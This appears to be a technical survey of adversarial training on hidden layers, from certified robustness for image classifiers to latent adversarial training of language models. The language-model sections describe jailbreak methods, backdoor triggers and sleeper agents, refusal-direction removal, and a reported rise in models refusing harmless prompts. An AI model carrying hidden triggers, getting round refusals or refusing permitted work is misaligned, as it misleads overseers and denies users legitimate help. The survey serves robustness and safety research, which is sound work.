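Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, aimed at robustness instead. They add a perturbation r_m at every layer m and use gradients from the same batch. The gradient with respect to r_m equals the gradient with respect to the features at layer m, which backpropagation computes anyway, so a perturbation at every layer needs almost no extra computation. Each of k steps updates the perturbation by

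$$r_m \leftarrow (1-\eta)\, r_m + \frac{\rho}{k}\,\frac{g_m}{\|g_m\|},$$

where g_m is the gradient. Every step adds a vector of length ρ/k and shrinks what was there before, so r_m never grows longer than ρ and needs no projection.

Liu and colleagues tested accuracy under standard input attacks and 75 kinds of image corruption, such as Gaussian noise and pixelation. They report that robustness to both improved and that perturbing only the early layers was enough. This is probably because an early layer's features are still close to the image, so perturbations there resemble those an input attack causes.

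A similar method uses random noise. Lim, Erichson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Feature Mixup*, choose a layer at random, blend the feature vectors and labels of two images, and add noise to the blend. They prove that, for small perturbations, the resulting loss is approximately an upper bound on a worst-case loss over input balls plus a smoothness penalty. The radius of each ball is proportional to

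$$\frac{\text{slope of the output with respect to the features}}{\text{slope of the output with respect to the input}},$$

so it shrinks if the encoder stretches the changes that matter to the output. This is a local counterpart of dividing by the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The proof makes strong assumptions, however. There are only two classes, the network already classifies all the training images correctly, and the head is linear near their features. The radius also comes from the blending and not from the noise.

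### The all-layer margin

Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification via an All-Layer Margin*, also perturb every layer at once, but scale each perturbation by the length of the preceding layer's features. If the network applies the functions f₁, …, f_k in turn, the perturbed features are

$$h_1 = f_1(x) + \delta_1 \|x\|, \qquad h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}) + \delta_i \|h_{i-1}\|.$$

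The all-layer margin is the smallest combined perturbation that makes the answer wrong:

$$m(x,y) = \min \sqrt{\|\delta_1\|^2 + \dots + \|\delta_k\|^2} \quad \text{such that } h_k \text{ gives an answer other than } y.$$

It is zero if the network is already wrong at x.

This scaling makes a feature perturbation equivalent to a change in the weights. If we change a linear layer's weight matrix by Δ, its output changes by Δh_{i−1}, whose norm is at most ‖Δ‖‖h_{i−1}‖. Conversely, for every δ_i there is a Δ of norm ‖δ_i‖ that changes the output by exactly δ_i‖h_{i−1}‖. So if we perturb only the linear layers, the all-layer margin measures how much we would have to change the weights to make the network misclassify this image.

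In a simple example, a network multiplies the number 1 by a₁, …, a_k in turn and answers according to the sign of the result. The correct answer is "positive", and all the multipliers are positive. The smallest perturbation that changes the sign cancels the smallest multiplier, so the all-layer margin m is min(a₁, …, a_k). Ten layers that each multiply by 2 give a score of 1,024 but a margin of 2. Doubling one multiplier and halving another leaves the score the same but reduces the margin to 1, so moving scale from one layer to another does not help here. Doubling every multiplier would double the margin.

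### What the margin implies about unseen images

Wei and Ma use the margin to bound the error on new images from the same source as the training images. If the network classifies all n training images correctly, then with high probability

$$\text{test error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C_1 + \dots + C_k}{\sqrt{n}}\; \sqrt{\frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{m(x_j, y_j)^2}}\; \log^2 n + \zeta.$$

Here C_i measures the complexity of the set of functions available to layer i, which for a neural network grows with the size of the weights. The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant", and ζ is a small term that shrinks roughly as 1/n. The bound is low if the margins on the training images are large compared with the sum of the layers' complexities. Scaling up all the weights increases both the margins and the complexities, so it doesn't improve the bound.

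Many earlier bounds use the gap between the output scores instead and multiply the layers' norms together. In the ten-layer example, lowering every multiplier from 2 to 1.9 reduces the score from 1,024 to 613, because each layer amplifies the changes made before it. The all-layer margin falls only from 2 to 1.9.

Wei and Ma prove that this holds in general. Take two networks with layers f_i and f̂_i, and a perturbation that makes the first one wrong. At each layer, add the difference between the two layers' outputs, divided by ‖h_{i−1}‖, to the perturbation of the second network. Both networks then have the same features at every layer, so the second one is wrong too. Each correction cancels a difference at the layer where it arises, before later layers can amplify it. The two margins therefore differ by at most

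$$\sqrt{\|f_1 - \hat f_1\|^2 + \dots + \|f_k - \hat f_k\|^2},$$

where each norm is the largest difference between two layers' outputs relative to the length of their input. This is why the complexities add up instead of multiplying. A margin that perturbs only one layer doesn't have this property, since it can't correct the differences at the others.

Depth can still matter by affecting the margins. For smooth activation functions, Wei and Ma prove a lower bound on the margin m that depends on the score gap, the lengths of the hidden features and the slopes between layers, all evaluated on the training images. In practice these slopes are much smaller than a product of norms allows, but a deep network could still have tiny margins.

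The bound is probably too loose to give an informative number. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, log²n/√n is about 0.52. Even if we ignore the hidden constant, the bound falls below 100% only if the total complexity is less than about twice the typical margin, which is unlikely for a wide network.

The bound also limits only the average error on unseen images, so it is not a certificate for any particular image. Wei and Ma extend it to robust error, the share of unseen images on which some perturbation within a given ball causes a mistake. To do this, they replace m with its smallest value over the ball around each training image. This version requires the network to be correct throughout all of those balls, which is hard to verify.

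An image's margin m could be used to certify robustness to input changes. If f₁ has Lipschitz constant L₁, an input change v moves the first layer's output by at most L₁‖v‖, which corresponds to a δ₁ of length at most L₁‖v‖/‖x‖. So no input change shorter than m‖x‖/L₁ can alter a correct answer. This requires a proven lower bound on m, but a gradient search gives only an upper bound.

### Training for a large all-layer margin

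Wei and Ma's training algorithm, all-layer margin optimization (AMO), replaces the limit on the perturbation with a penalty. It looks for a δ that maximizes

$$\text{loss}(F(x, \delta), y) - \lambda\|\delta\|^2$$

by gradient steps, and then updates the weights on the perturbed loss. In the experiments, δ starts at zero and takes a single step. The penalty has no effect on that first step, so AMO simply moves every perturbed layer slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

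The table shows the error on held-out CIFAR-10 images for two sizes of WideResNet, an image classifier.

| Setting | Smaller network, standard | Smaller network, AMO | Larger network, standard | Larger network, AMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training data | 4.15% | 3.42% | 3.82% | 3.00% |
| No data augmentation | 9.59% | 6.74% | 8.28% | 6.47% |
| 20% of labels random | 9.43% | 6.72% | 8.17% | 6.01% |
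| Under attack, L-infinity 8/255 | 48.75% | 45.94% | 45.47% | 42.38% |

The last row compares ordinary adversarial training with a version that perturbs the image and the hidden layers together. Perturbing both lowers the error by about three percentage points against a 50-step attack with ten restarts. Each figure is the lowest error reached during a single training run, so all are somewhat optimistic. Dropout, an older method that randomly switches off hidden units during training, did not give the same improvement on clean images.

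### A feature ball behind a distance-limiting encoder

To get certificates from hidden-layer training, we can fix the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, use an encoder with a constant of 1 and replace the usual linear head with a small nonlinear network. They train with the objective above, perturbing only the head's input. Because the constant is 1, the encoder can't make the perturbation relatively smaller by enlarging its features, and any radius they certify for the head in feature space also holds in input space.

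The nonlinear head was accurate without this training, but its certified radii were often very small. Singla and Feizi therefore also penalize the head's curvature, which limits how quickly its slope can change and makes a larger radius provable. With these changes and a new pooling layer, their best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255 rose from 63.3% to 67.1%, and their best clean accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.6%. *LipNeXt* has since exceeded both figures.

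### COLT: searching inside an enclosure

A ball still contains many feature vectors that no allowed input produces. Suppose the encoder is diag(10, 0.1) and each input number can change by up to 0.1. The first feature can then move by up to 1 and the second by up to 0.01. The input change has an L2 length of up to 0.14, so a ball based on the Lipschitz constant, 10, needs a radius of 1.4. The head then has to withstand shifts in the second feature up to 140 times larger than any that can occur. Interval propagation gives a box with the correct width for each feature. Doubling the features also doubles the box, so the network can't lower its loss just by rescaling them.

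*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) presents COLT, which trains the head on the worst points it can find inside a region enclosing all the features that allowed inputs can reach. COLT uses zonotopes for these regions, which are more precise than boxes because they capture how features depend on each other. For an encoder that maps a number x between −1 and 1 to (x, x), the box is a square, while the zonotope is just the diagonal line segment that inputs can reach.

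COLT starts with ordinary adversarial training of the whole network. It then freezes the first layer, computes a region containing all of that layer's possible outputs, and trains the remaining layers on adversarial points found within that region. Next it freezes the second layer, and so on. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that a weight rising from 0 to 1 makes the transition between stages gradual.

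On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, Balunovic and Vechev reached 60.5% certified accuracy and 78.4% clean accuracy, while the best concurrent method had 54.0% and 71.5%. However, the early layers are frozen before the search inside their enclosure begins, so training can't adjust them to make it smaller. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that damaging feature vectors are easy to find in a loose enclosure and lie far from its boundary. Training on them alone therefore doesn't guarantee a tighter enclosure. COLT adds regularization terms to limit the looseness, but its networks still need a slow, exact certification method. Balunovic and Vechev warn that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

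### TAPS: training both parts together

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, introduced TAPS, which trains the encoder and the head at the same time. Interval propagation gives a box around the encoder's possible outputs, and TAPS then searches the box separately for each rival class j, looking for the feature vector that raises j's score most relative to that of the correct class y. The loss combines the results:

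$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} \exp\Big(\max_{z \in \text{box}} \big(g_j(z) - g_y(z)\big)\Big)\Big).$$

To train the encoder, we need to know how the worst point would move if the edges of the box moved. This question has no well-defined answer, so TAPS uses a rule. For each feature, the lower edge receives the full gradient if the worst point lies on it, a smaller share if the point is farther away, and nothing if the point is at least halfway across the box. The same rule applies to the upper edge. For example, if a feature ranges from 0 to 4 and the worst point is at 1, the lower edge receives half of the gradient and the upper edge receives none. The encoder thus learns to pull in the sides of the box that cause the high loss.

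If the search always found the maximum over the box, the TAPS loss would be an upper bound on the worst loss over the input ball, because the box contains every feature vector that the ball can produce. But a gradient search can miss the maximum. Suppose the rival class's score minus the correct class's score reaches at most −0.5 on feature vectors that inputs in the ball can produce, and 1 in the whole box. A search that returns −0.2 overestimates the worst case over the ball, and one that returns −0.8 underestimates it. The box's extra feature vectors raise the estimate and missing the maximum lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. The TAPS loss is therefore usually much closer to the true worst loss than the loss from interval propagation alone, but a low TAPS loss doesn't prove that the classifier is robust.

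The certificate therefore has to come from a separate verifier after training. Mao and colleagues use MN-BaB, which checks the whole network on the original input ball and doesn't use the box at the hidden layer. It first computes approximate bounds, then splits uncertain ReLU units only if those bounds aren't tight enough. The certificate is valid however the network was trained, but training determines whether the verifier finishes in a reasonable time.

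For this reason, TAPS multiplies its loss by the interval loss, which is the loss from interval propagation over the whole network. The next table shows MNIST results at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 for different weights on the gradient of the TAPS loss. The last two rows cover only part of the test set, because certification took too long.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Average certification time (seconds) |
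|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss only | 97.6% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 2.3 |
| Both, TAPS weight 5 | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 6.9 |
| Both, TAPS weight 15 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 91.6% | 42.8 |
| TAPS loss only | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% | 817.1 |

The network trained on the TAPS loss alone withstands attacks about as well as the others, but the verifier can certify only 17.5% of the images. Hidden-layer training can apparently make a network robust without making that robustness provable.

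The best cut depends on the input radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, giving the head more layers raised certified accuracy over a wide range of cuts. At 8/255, certified accuracy was highest with only one ReLU layer in the head.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Papers on certified training often compare a carefully tuned new method with old figures for competing methods. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods on the same seven-layer network with equal tuning for their benchmark, *CTBENCH*. SABR applies interval propagation to a small box around an adversarial image, STAPS combines SABR with TAPS, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval loss. The table shows the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results alongside COLT's original figures.

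| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 88.7% | About 0 | 78.7% | About 0 |
| COLT (2020, not retuned) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| Interval loss | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| TAPS | 74.4% | 61.3% | 50.0% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| STAPS | 77.1% | 64.2% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
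| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |

At 2/255, every newer method clearly improves on the plain interval loss. TAPS and STAPS are no longer ahead, since MTL-IBP does slightly better without searching at a hidden layer. At 8/255, the five retuned certified methods are within 0.3 percentage points of each other, less than the sampling error on 10,000 images, but the newer methods have better clean accuracy. SortNet, a 2022 architecture whose units limit L-infinity changes by design, certifies 40.4% at 8/255 but only 56.9% at 2/255.

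The zeros for adversarial training mean that the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. That network still classified 72.4% of images correctly under attack at 2/255, so its true robustness may be far above zero. Mao and colleagues' benchmark also helps explain why certified networks are easier to verify. On MNIST at radius 0.1, networks trained with the interval loss had about a third as many ReLU units that switched state near an image as networks trained with a strong form of adversarial training.

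Two papers from 2026 try to combine the strengths of both kinds of training by having a certified network learn from an adversarially trained teacher. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the student's encoder h to stay close to the clean features of the teacher's encoder h_t, by limiting

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|h(x') - h_t(x)\|^2.$$

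Attacks give a lower bound on this maximum. FARE uses only that bound, while De Palma also computes an upper bound. Interval propagation gives a range for each feature, and the upper bound uses the end of the range farther from the teacher's value. For example, if the student's feature lies between 1 and 5 and the teacher's is 2, that feature contributes (5 − 2)² = 9. The training loss interpolates between the two bounds. De Palma reports that training with a teacher gives significantly better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than the same methods without one.

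*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* has the student match the teacher's class probabilities on attacked images instead of its features, and uses interval propagation only for the classification loss. With the same setup, matching probabilities gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching features. This is plausibly because many feature shifts don't change the class the head predicts, so forcing every feature to stay near the teacher's value constrains the student more than certification requires.

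## Training language models against hidden-state perturbations

Researchers began perturbing the hidden states of language models partly as a substitute for failure-causing prompts they could not find. An attacker or researcher can compute a damaging input for an image classifier, but may be unable to write down the prompt that makes a language model fail. Searching for that prompt is slow because text is discrete, and some dangerous prompts depend on information that nobody has yet.

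### Describing an input instead of producing it

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) considers a model that behaves well throughout training but badly on some input it meets after release. Ordinary adversarial training would use an adversary to find that input, then penalize the model for behaving badly on it. But the adversary may be unable to produce the input. In an example from Paul Christiano, who proposed relaxed adversarial training, a model misbehaves only if its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody had factored. The adversary would have to factor the number to expose the model, but the model could still fail later, once someone publishes the factors.

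Christiano's solution was to relax the adversary's task. The adversary only has to describe a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", and the training process estimates how the model would behave in it. Such a description is called a pseudo-input. Christiano requires that the adversary can easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves badly, if any exists, and that the model can still feasibly behave well on all pseudo-inputs. The second requirement excludes descriptions like "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because they already specify the bad behaviour. Hubinger prefers to weight descriptions instead of excluding them, using a penalty that multiplies the probability that the situation occurs after release by the probability that the model behaves badly if it does.

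### A hidden-state perturbation as a description

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) credit posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for the idea of perturbing hidden states instead of inputs. Suppose the encoder checks whether the input contains the factors and stores the result in one feature, 0 for no and 1 for yes. The head misbehaves when this feature exceeds 0.5. The adversary can't produce an input that contains the factors, but it can easily find by gradient search that raising the feature from 0 to slightly above 0.5 causes the failure.

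This works only if the model performs the check before the cut. If the head performs it after the cut, the adversary has to find feature vectors that pass the check. Finding them could be as hard as factoring the number, unless some vectors that no text produces also pass.

A perturbed hidden state may represent a situation no input can create. Casper and colleagues accept this and see it as the source of the method's potential, because the larger search space may include failures that developers missed. But searching that space can also violate Christiano's second condition. Near the last layer, a large perturbation can write the harmful answer directly into the hidden state, and the head may have no information left that would let the model refuse. The ball also has nothing like Hubinger's weights, so every vector within the radius counts equally, however unlikely a real prompt is to produce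 it.

Casper and colleagues try to limit this by clipping each perturbed feature to the range it takes in the current batch. This keeps each feature's value normal, but the combination of values can still be abnormal.

### Latent adversarial training

Their method, latent adversarial training, uses the same min-max objective as hidden-layer training for image classifiers. They want the model to avoid failures that its developers did not foresee, rather than to stop an attacker who can edit hidden states, so they test it on kinds of attack that they left out of training.

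They also test it on backdoors. They train each model on data with a few poisoned examples, which teach it to respond wrongly to certain triggers. Then they fine-tune it on clean data while adversarially perturbing the hidden layer, adversarially perturbing the input (the token embeddings, for text), or adding random noise of the same size to the hidden layer.

The table compares the two adversarial methods. The percentages show how much more the hidden-layer method increased the area under the curve of best trade-offs between clean and robust performance.

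| Task | Perturbed layer | Unseen attacks or unwanted text | Hidden triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | After the residual blocks | Hidden layer better, by 68% | Hidden layer better, by 68% for patches and 1.5% for natural features |
| Text classification, DeBERTa | 3 of 24 | Hidden layer better, by 1.1% | Hidden layer better, by 1.0% |
| Text generation, Llama 2 7B, first dataset | 4 of 32 | No clear difference | Hidden layer better |
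| Text generation, Llama 2 7B, second dataset | 4 of 32 | Hidden layer better | Embeddings better |

For images, all the best trade-offs came from adversarial hidden-layer training, so random noise could not replace a worst-case search. For text classification, its advantage was tiny, and both random noise and embedding training did better at some points on the trade-off curve. For text generation, the two experiments used the same triggers but gave opposite results on which method removed them better. In some configurations, all three methods strengthened the triggers, even though the fine-tuning data contained no triggers.

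Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by trying several and looking for high clean and robust performance. A developer can't measure robustness to an unforeseen failure, and so can't choose the layer this way. Casper and colleagues also found the method less predictable than input training, and acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

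### Steering the perturbation towards a known failure

The original method looks for any perturbation that makes the desired answer less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, instead look for one that produces a specific kind of bad answer. Let x be a harmful request, c a refusal and r a harmful answer, and let P(r | z) be the probability that the head gives r when the hidden state is z. The attack minimizes

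$$-\log P(r \mid h(x)+\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P(c \mid h(x)+\delta)\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The model is then trained to minimize the same expression with c and r swapped and δ still applied. Another term, computed on harmless requests without perturbation, either trains the model on good answers or penalizes it for departing from the original model's predictions.

Perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four evenly spaced layers. On Llama 3 8B, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 of 32. They chose a separate L2 limit for each layer by trying different values. They perturbed only the token positions in the prompt, not the answer.

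The next table shows how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The last column shows the results when refusal training also included perturbations of both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

| Type of attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
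| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker begins the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search, older method | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Token search, newer method | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The perturbations lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. These results don't separate the effect of the hidden layers from that of the embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations alone on Llama 2 7B, and found that adding hidden-layer perturbations gave the best average robustness. This method also matched or beat R2D2, which trains on adversarial text, on all but one measure, and used less than 1/700 as many forward and backward passes. They still found prompts by hand that got past the Llama 3 model.

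Training against perturbations that aim at a specific failure helps more against some attacks than others. When the perturbation only made refusal less likely, without also favouring the harmful answer, robustness was usually similar or slightly worse, but it was much worse against the newer token search and against attacks that write the start of the model's answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove hidden triggers from five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully whenever a secret keyword appeared. They fine-tuned the models to prefer harmless answers, without using the real keywords. A separate model then scored the answers, with higher scores meaning safer answers. For one keyword, the score was −12.9 before fine-tuning, −8.7 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.7 after fine-tuning with hidden-state perturbations. For another, the scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0.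 MMLU scores usually fell by less than one percentage point.

The paper overstates its result when it suggests that this solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models whose hidden bad behaviour survives safety training. The perturbations targeted roughly the same bad behaviour that the keywords triggered, and a developer who doesn't know what a hidden trigger does wouldn't know what to target.

The third application is unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a model. Training optimizes the perturbations to restore the knowledge and the model to suppress it. After unlearning the Harry Potter books, a model given a summary of them scored 0.116 for familiarity when trained without perturbations and 0.039 when trained with them, compared with 0.575 for the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested how easily hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge came back after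 unlearning, by retraining the models on the same two examples for up to 20 steps. This closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model for models trained without perturbations and 59.9% for those trained with them. Much of the knowledge evidently remained after unlearning in both cases.

The problem of impossible situations also arose with one unlearning method. At an earlier layer, the perturbation had to be smaller, or the adversary kept the model from unlearning at all. In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the hidden states so that the limit on perturbation size allowed larger changes in directions where real features vary more. The model forgot less but kept more of its general ability. Casper and colleagues used a simpler method, rescaling each feature separately, and found no clear difference.

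The trigger and unlearning experiments compare each method with and without hidden-state perturbations, but they don't test embedding perturbations or random noise. They therefore support adding a perturbation, but not applying it to a hidden layer rather than elsewhere.

### What later studies found

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states on harmful and harmless requests in three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with Casper and colleagues' untargeted hidden-layer method. In the hidden-layer version, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% in the embedding version.

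They then removed from each model the main direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in its hidden states. The embedding version still refused 38.1% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 16.9% for the hidden-layer version. Abbas and colleagues conclude that hidden-layer training made the model more vulnerable to this attack than the original. But with 520 test requests, a gap of 3.5 percentage points could be due to chance. The advantage of embedding training is much clearer. Training against small perturbations at one layer evidently doesn't protect a model from someone who removes a whole direction at every layer.

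*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, by Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), compares targeted latent adversarial training with CC-Delta, a defence that leaves the model's weights unchanged. CC-Delta uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero. It identifies the features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, and shifts them back while the model runs. In the table, the safety score measures resistance to twelve jailbreaks, and the utility score averages general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. The CC-Delta results use a setting that keeps each of the three utility components within ten points of the original model.

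| Model | Original, safety / utility | Latent adversarial training | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 |

Latent adversarial training gives the higher safety score on every model, but it makes Llama much less useful, cutting fluency from 99.8 to 31.6 and instruction following from 84.5 to 17.4. A model that writes badly can't help much with harmful requests either, so part of Llama's safety score may reflect this damage. On Qwen, the same training barely reduces usefulness and beats CC-Delta on both measures.

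Assogba and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because latent adversarial training used about twice as much data. Their stated training objective also lacks the term for harmless requests, which would help explain the loss of utility if they trained without it. They used an L2 radius of 6 for all four models, but features have no natural unit, so a perturbation of that size can be mild in one model and severe in another.

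He et al. tried to reduce the computation this training requires for text classifiers. They freeze the model and train only a small correction to the hidden states at one layer, confined to a low-dimensional subspace. The table shows how often an attack that appends ten tokens found by search changes a correct answer.

| Task and model | No defence | Training on adversarial text | Embedding perturbations | Hidden-layer perturbations | Low-rank method |
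|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| Film reviews, Qwen 2.5 3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Film reviews, Pythia 1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| Spam, Pythia 1.4B | 96% | 11% | Not reported | 29% | 8% |
| Passwords, Pythia 1.4B | 92% | 4% | Not reported | 88% | 52% |

Perturbing a hidden layer works best on film reviews, though that method updated all the weights while the embedding method updated only a small add-on. The order reverses on the password task, where standard hidden-layer training barely helps, while training on adversarial text nearly eliminates the problem. The prompts in that task are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten extra tokens change them a great deal. He et al. suggest that hidden-state training transfers poorly to added text about as long as the prompt.

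### Which unseen prompts the training covers

If we could convert training against hidden-state perturbations into a guarantee, it would work like the earlier theorem, with prompts in place of images. Let H(x) be the hidden states of a training prompt x at the perturbed layer, and ε the radius. The training covers an unseen prompt x′ only if some training prompt x satisfies

$$\|H(x') - H(x)\| \le \varepsilon$$

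and the head gives the desired answer throughout the ball around H(x). For the second part, the inner search would have to find the worst perturbation in the ball, and the model would have to answer correctly even there. The desired answer for x must also be right for x′, which fails if a harmless question lies inside the ball around a harmful one.

Even the first part is hard to satisfy for text. H(x) contains one vector per token, so prompts of different lengths have hidden states of different sizes, and the distance between them isn't defined. A prompt with ten added tokens is therefore not in the ball around the original prompt, whatever the radius. We could fix this by adding ten neutral placeholder tokens to the training prompt. In a left-to-right model, only the vectors at those ten positions would differ.

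A subtler problem affects answers longer than one token. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt's positions, but by layer 8, the vectors at the answer's positions also depend on the prompt. Replacing x with x′ changes both sets of vectors, while the perturbation changes only those at the prompt's positions. Strictly, a perturbation at layer 8 can reproduce the effect of x′ on the first token of the answer, but not in general on later tokens. The problem doesn't arise at the embeddings, because attention hasn't yet mixed information between positions.

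We could easily measure the distances by writing same-length variants of training prompts, running both through the trained model, and recording how often a variant falls within ε of its original. We would have to use the trained model because training can change the size of its features. We would also need to know whether ε applies to the whole prompt or to each position separately. Suppose every vector has length 10, and the vectors of two 20-token prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.9 at every position. The prompts are then about 4.5 apart at each position but 20 apart overall. An ε of 6 covers the variant if it applies to each position, but not if it applies to the whole prompt.

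Casadio and colleagues made this kind of comparison for sentence classifiers by counting how many unseen rewordings fell inside their verified regions. In the studies of latent adversarial training described here, researchers chose their budgets by tuning rather than by measuring how far apart prompts are. A budget that gives good results could therefore cover many variants of a training prompt or none.

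The second part of the condition fails too, because a search of a few gradient steps, typically 8 or 16, can miss the worst perturbation in the ball. To save computation, He and colleagues search for perturbations on a pruned copy of the model. On film reviews, the token attack succeeded against Pythia 26% of the time after training with perturbations found on the full model, 33% after a quarter of the units in the copy's feed-forward layers were removed, and 89% after half were removed. The radius was the same each time, but the weaker search no longer found the perturbations that mattered for resisting the attack.

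### Gains without coverage

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, provide the clearest sign that the gains don't come from coverage. They trained Qwen3 8B to disagree with 66 short statements from personality tests, such as "I insult people", while perturbations pushed it to agree. They applied these perturbations at the embeddings and four hidden layers, with a radius of 6. The statements don't mention dangerous requests or jailbreaks, yet success rates fell to nearly zero for direct harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak. Long jailbreak prompts are very unlikely to lie in small balls around these statements, so the improvement must come from how the model generalizes.

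This kind of generalization can also make models refuse harmless requests. Merzouk and colleagues tested the models on harmless prompts that look harmful. The original model refused 53% of them, their model 66%, and a model with standard latent adversarial training 99%. When they shuffled the labels or used irrelevant personality statements, attack success could still be low, but general ability fell severely. A low attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to recognize harmful requests.

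The gains from latent adversarial training are evidence that a model is more likely to resist attacks similar to those in the tests, and the results on unseen jailbreaks and hidden triggers suggest that some of this robustness carries over further. But they don't guarantee robustness, because no prompt has a certified radius. To get one, we would have to bound the head's behaviour over the whole ball. With a cut at layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the head has 24 layers, while the vision transformers in the current verification competition have two or three.

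## How trained networks respond to noise in their hidden layers

Nobody can yet prove that the later layers of a large model withstand every small change to a hidden state, but it is easy to make such changes and measure their effects. Trained networks tolerate random changes very well. Much of this section explains why that tolerance implies little about worst-case changes.

### Random noise fades

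Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise with 10% of the input's norm to the input of one layer, then measured the resulting error relative to the features at each later layer. This relative error fell rapidly as the noise passed through the network.

To see how this can happen, consider a layer that multiplies its n inputs z by a matrix A. Random noise is spread over all directions, so A stretches it by about ‖A‖_F/√n, where ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm. A stretches the signal by ‖Az‖/‖z‖. Now define

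$$\mu = \frac{\|Az\|}{\|A\|_F\,\|z\|}.$$

The layer multiplies the relative size of the noise by 1/(μ√n), so relative noise shrinks when μ is larger than 1/√n. For example, with n = 512 inputs and μ = 0.1, 10% noise becomes 4.4%.

The layer cushion is the smallest value of μ over the training images. A matrix with random weights has a μ of about 1/√n and leaves the relative noise unchanged, so training must be what makes the noise fade. Arora and colleagues found that training greatly increased the cushions, especially from layer 8 onwards. The interlayer cushion is the same ratio across several layers, with A replaced by the matrix of slopes between layer i and layer j. It describes the noise accurately only if the noise switches few ReLU units on or off, a condition they also checked.

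### From fading noise to generalization

If later layers suppress small errors, we can store each weight matrix less precisely without changing the answers much. Arora and colleagues replace A with

$$\hat A = \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle A, M_j\rangle\, M_j,$$

where the M_j are random matrices of 1s and −1s, fixed before anyone sees the training data, and ⟨A, M_j⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The compressed layer needs only the k numbers ⟨A, M_j⟩. The error this causes behaves like Gaussian noise, so the layers above shrink it. The k required at layer i is proportional to 1/(μ_i²μ_{i→}²), where μ_i is the layer cushion and μ_{i→} is the smallest interlayer cushion from that layer onwards, capped at 1/√n. Larger cushions therefore allow more compression.

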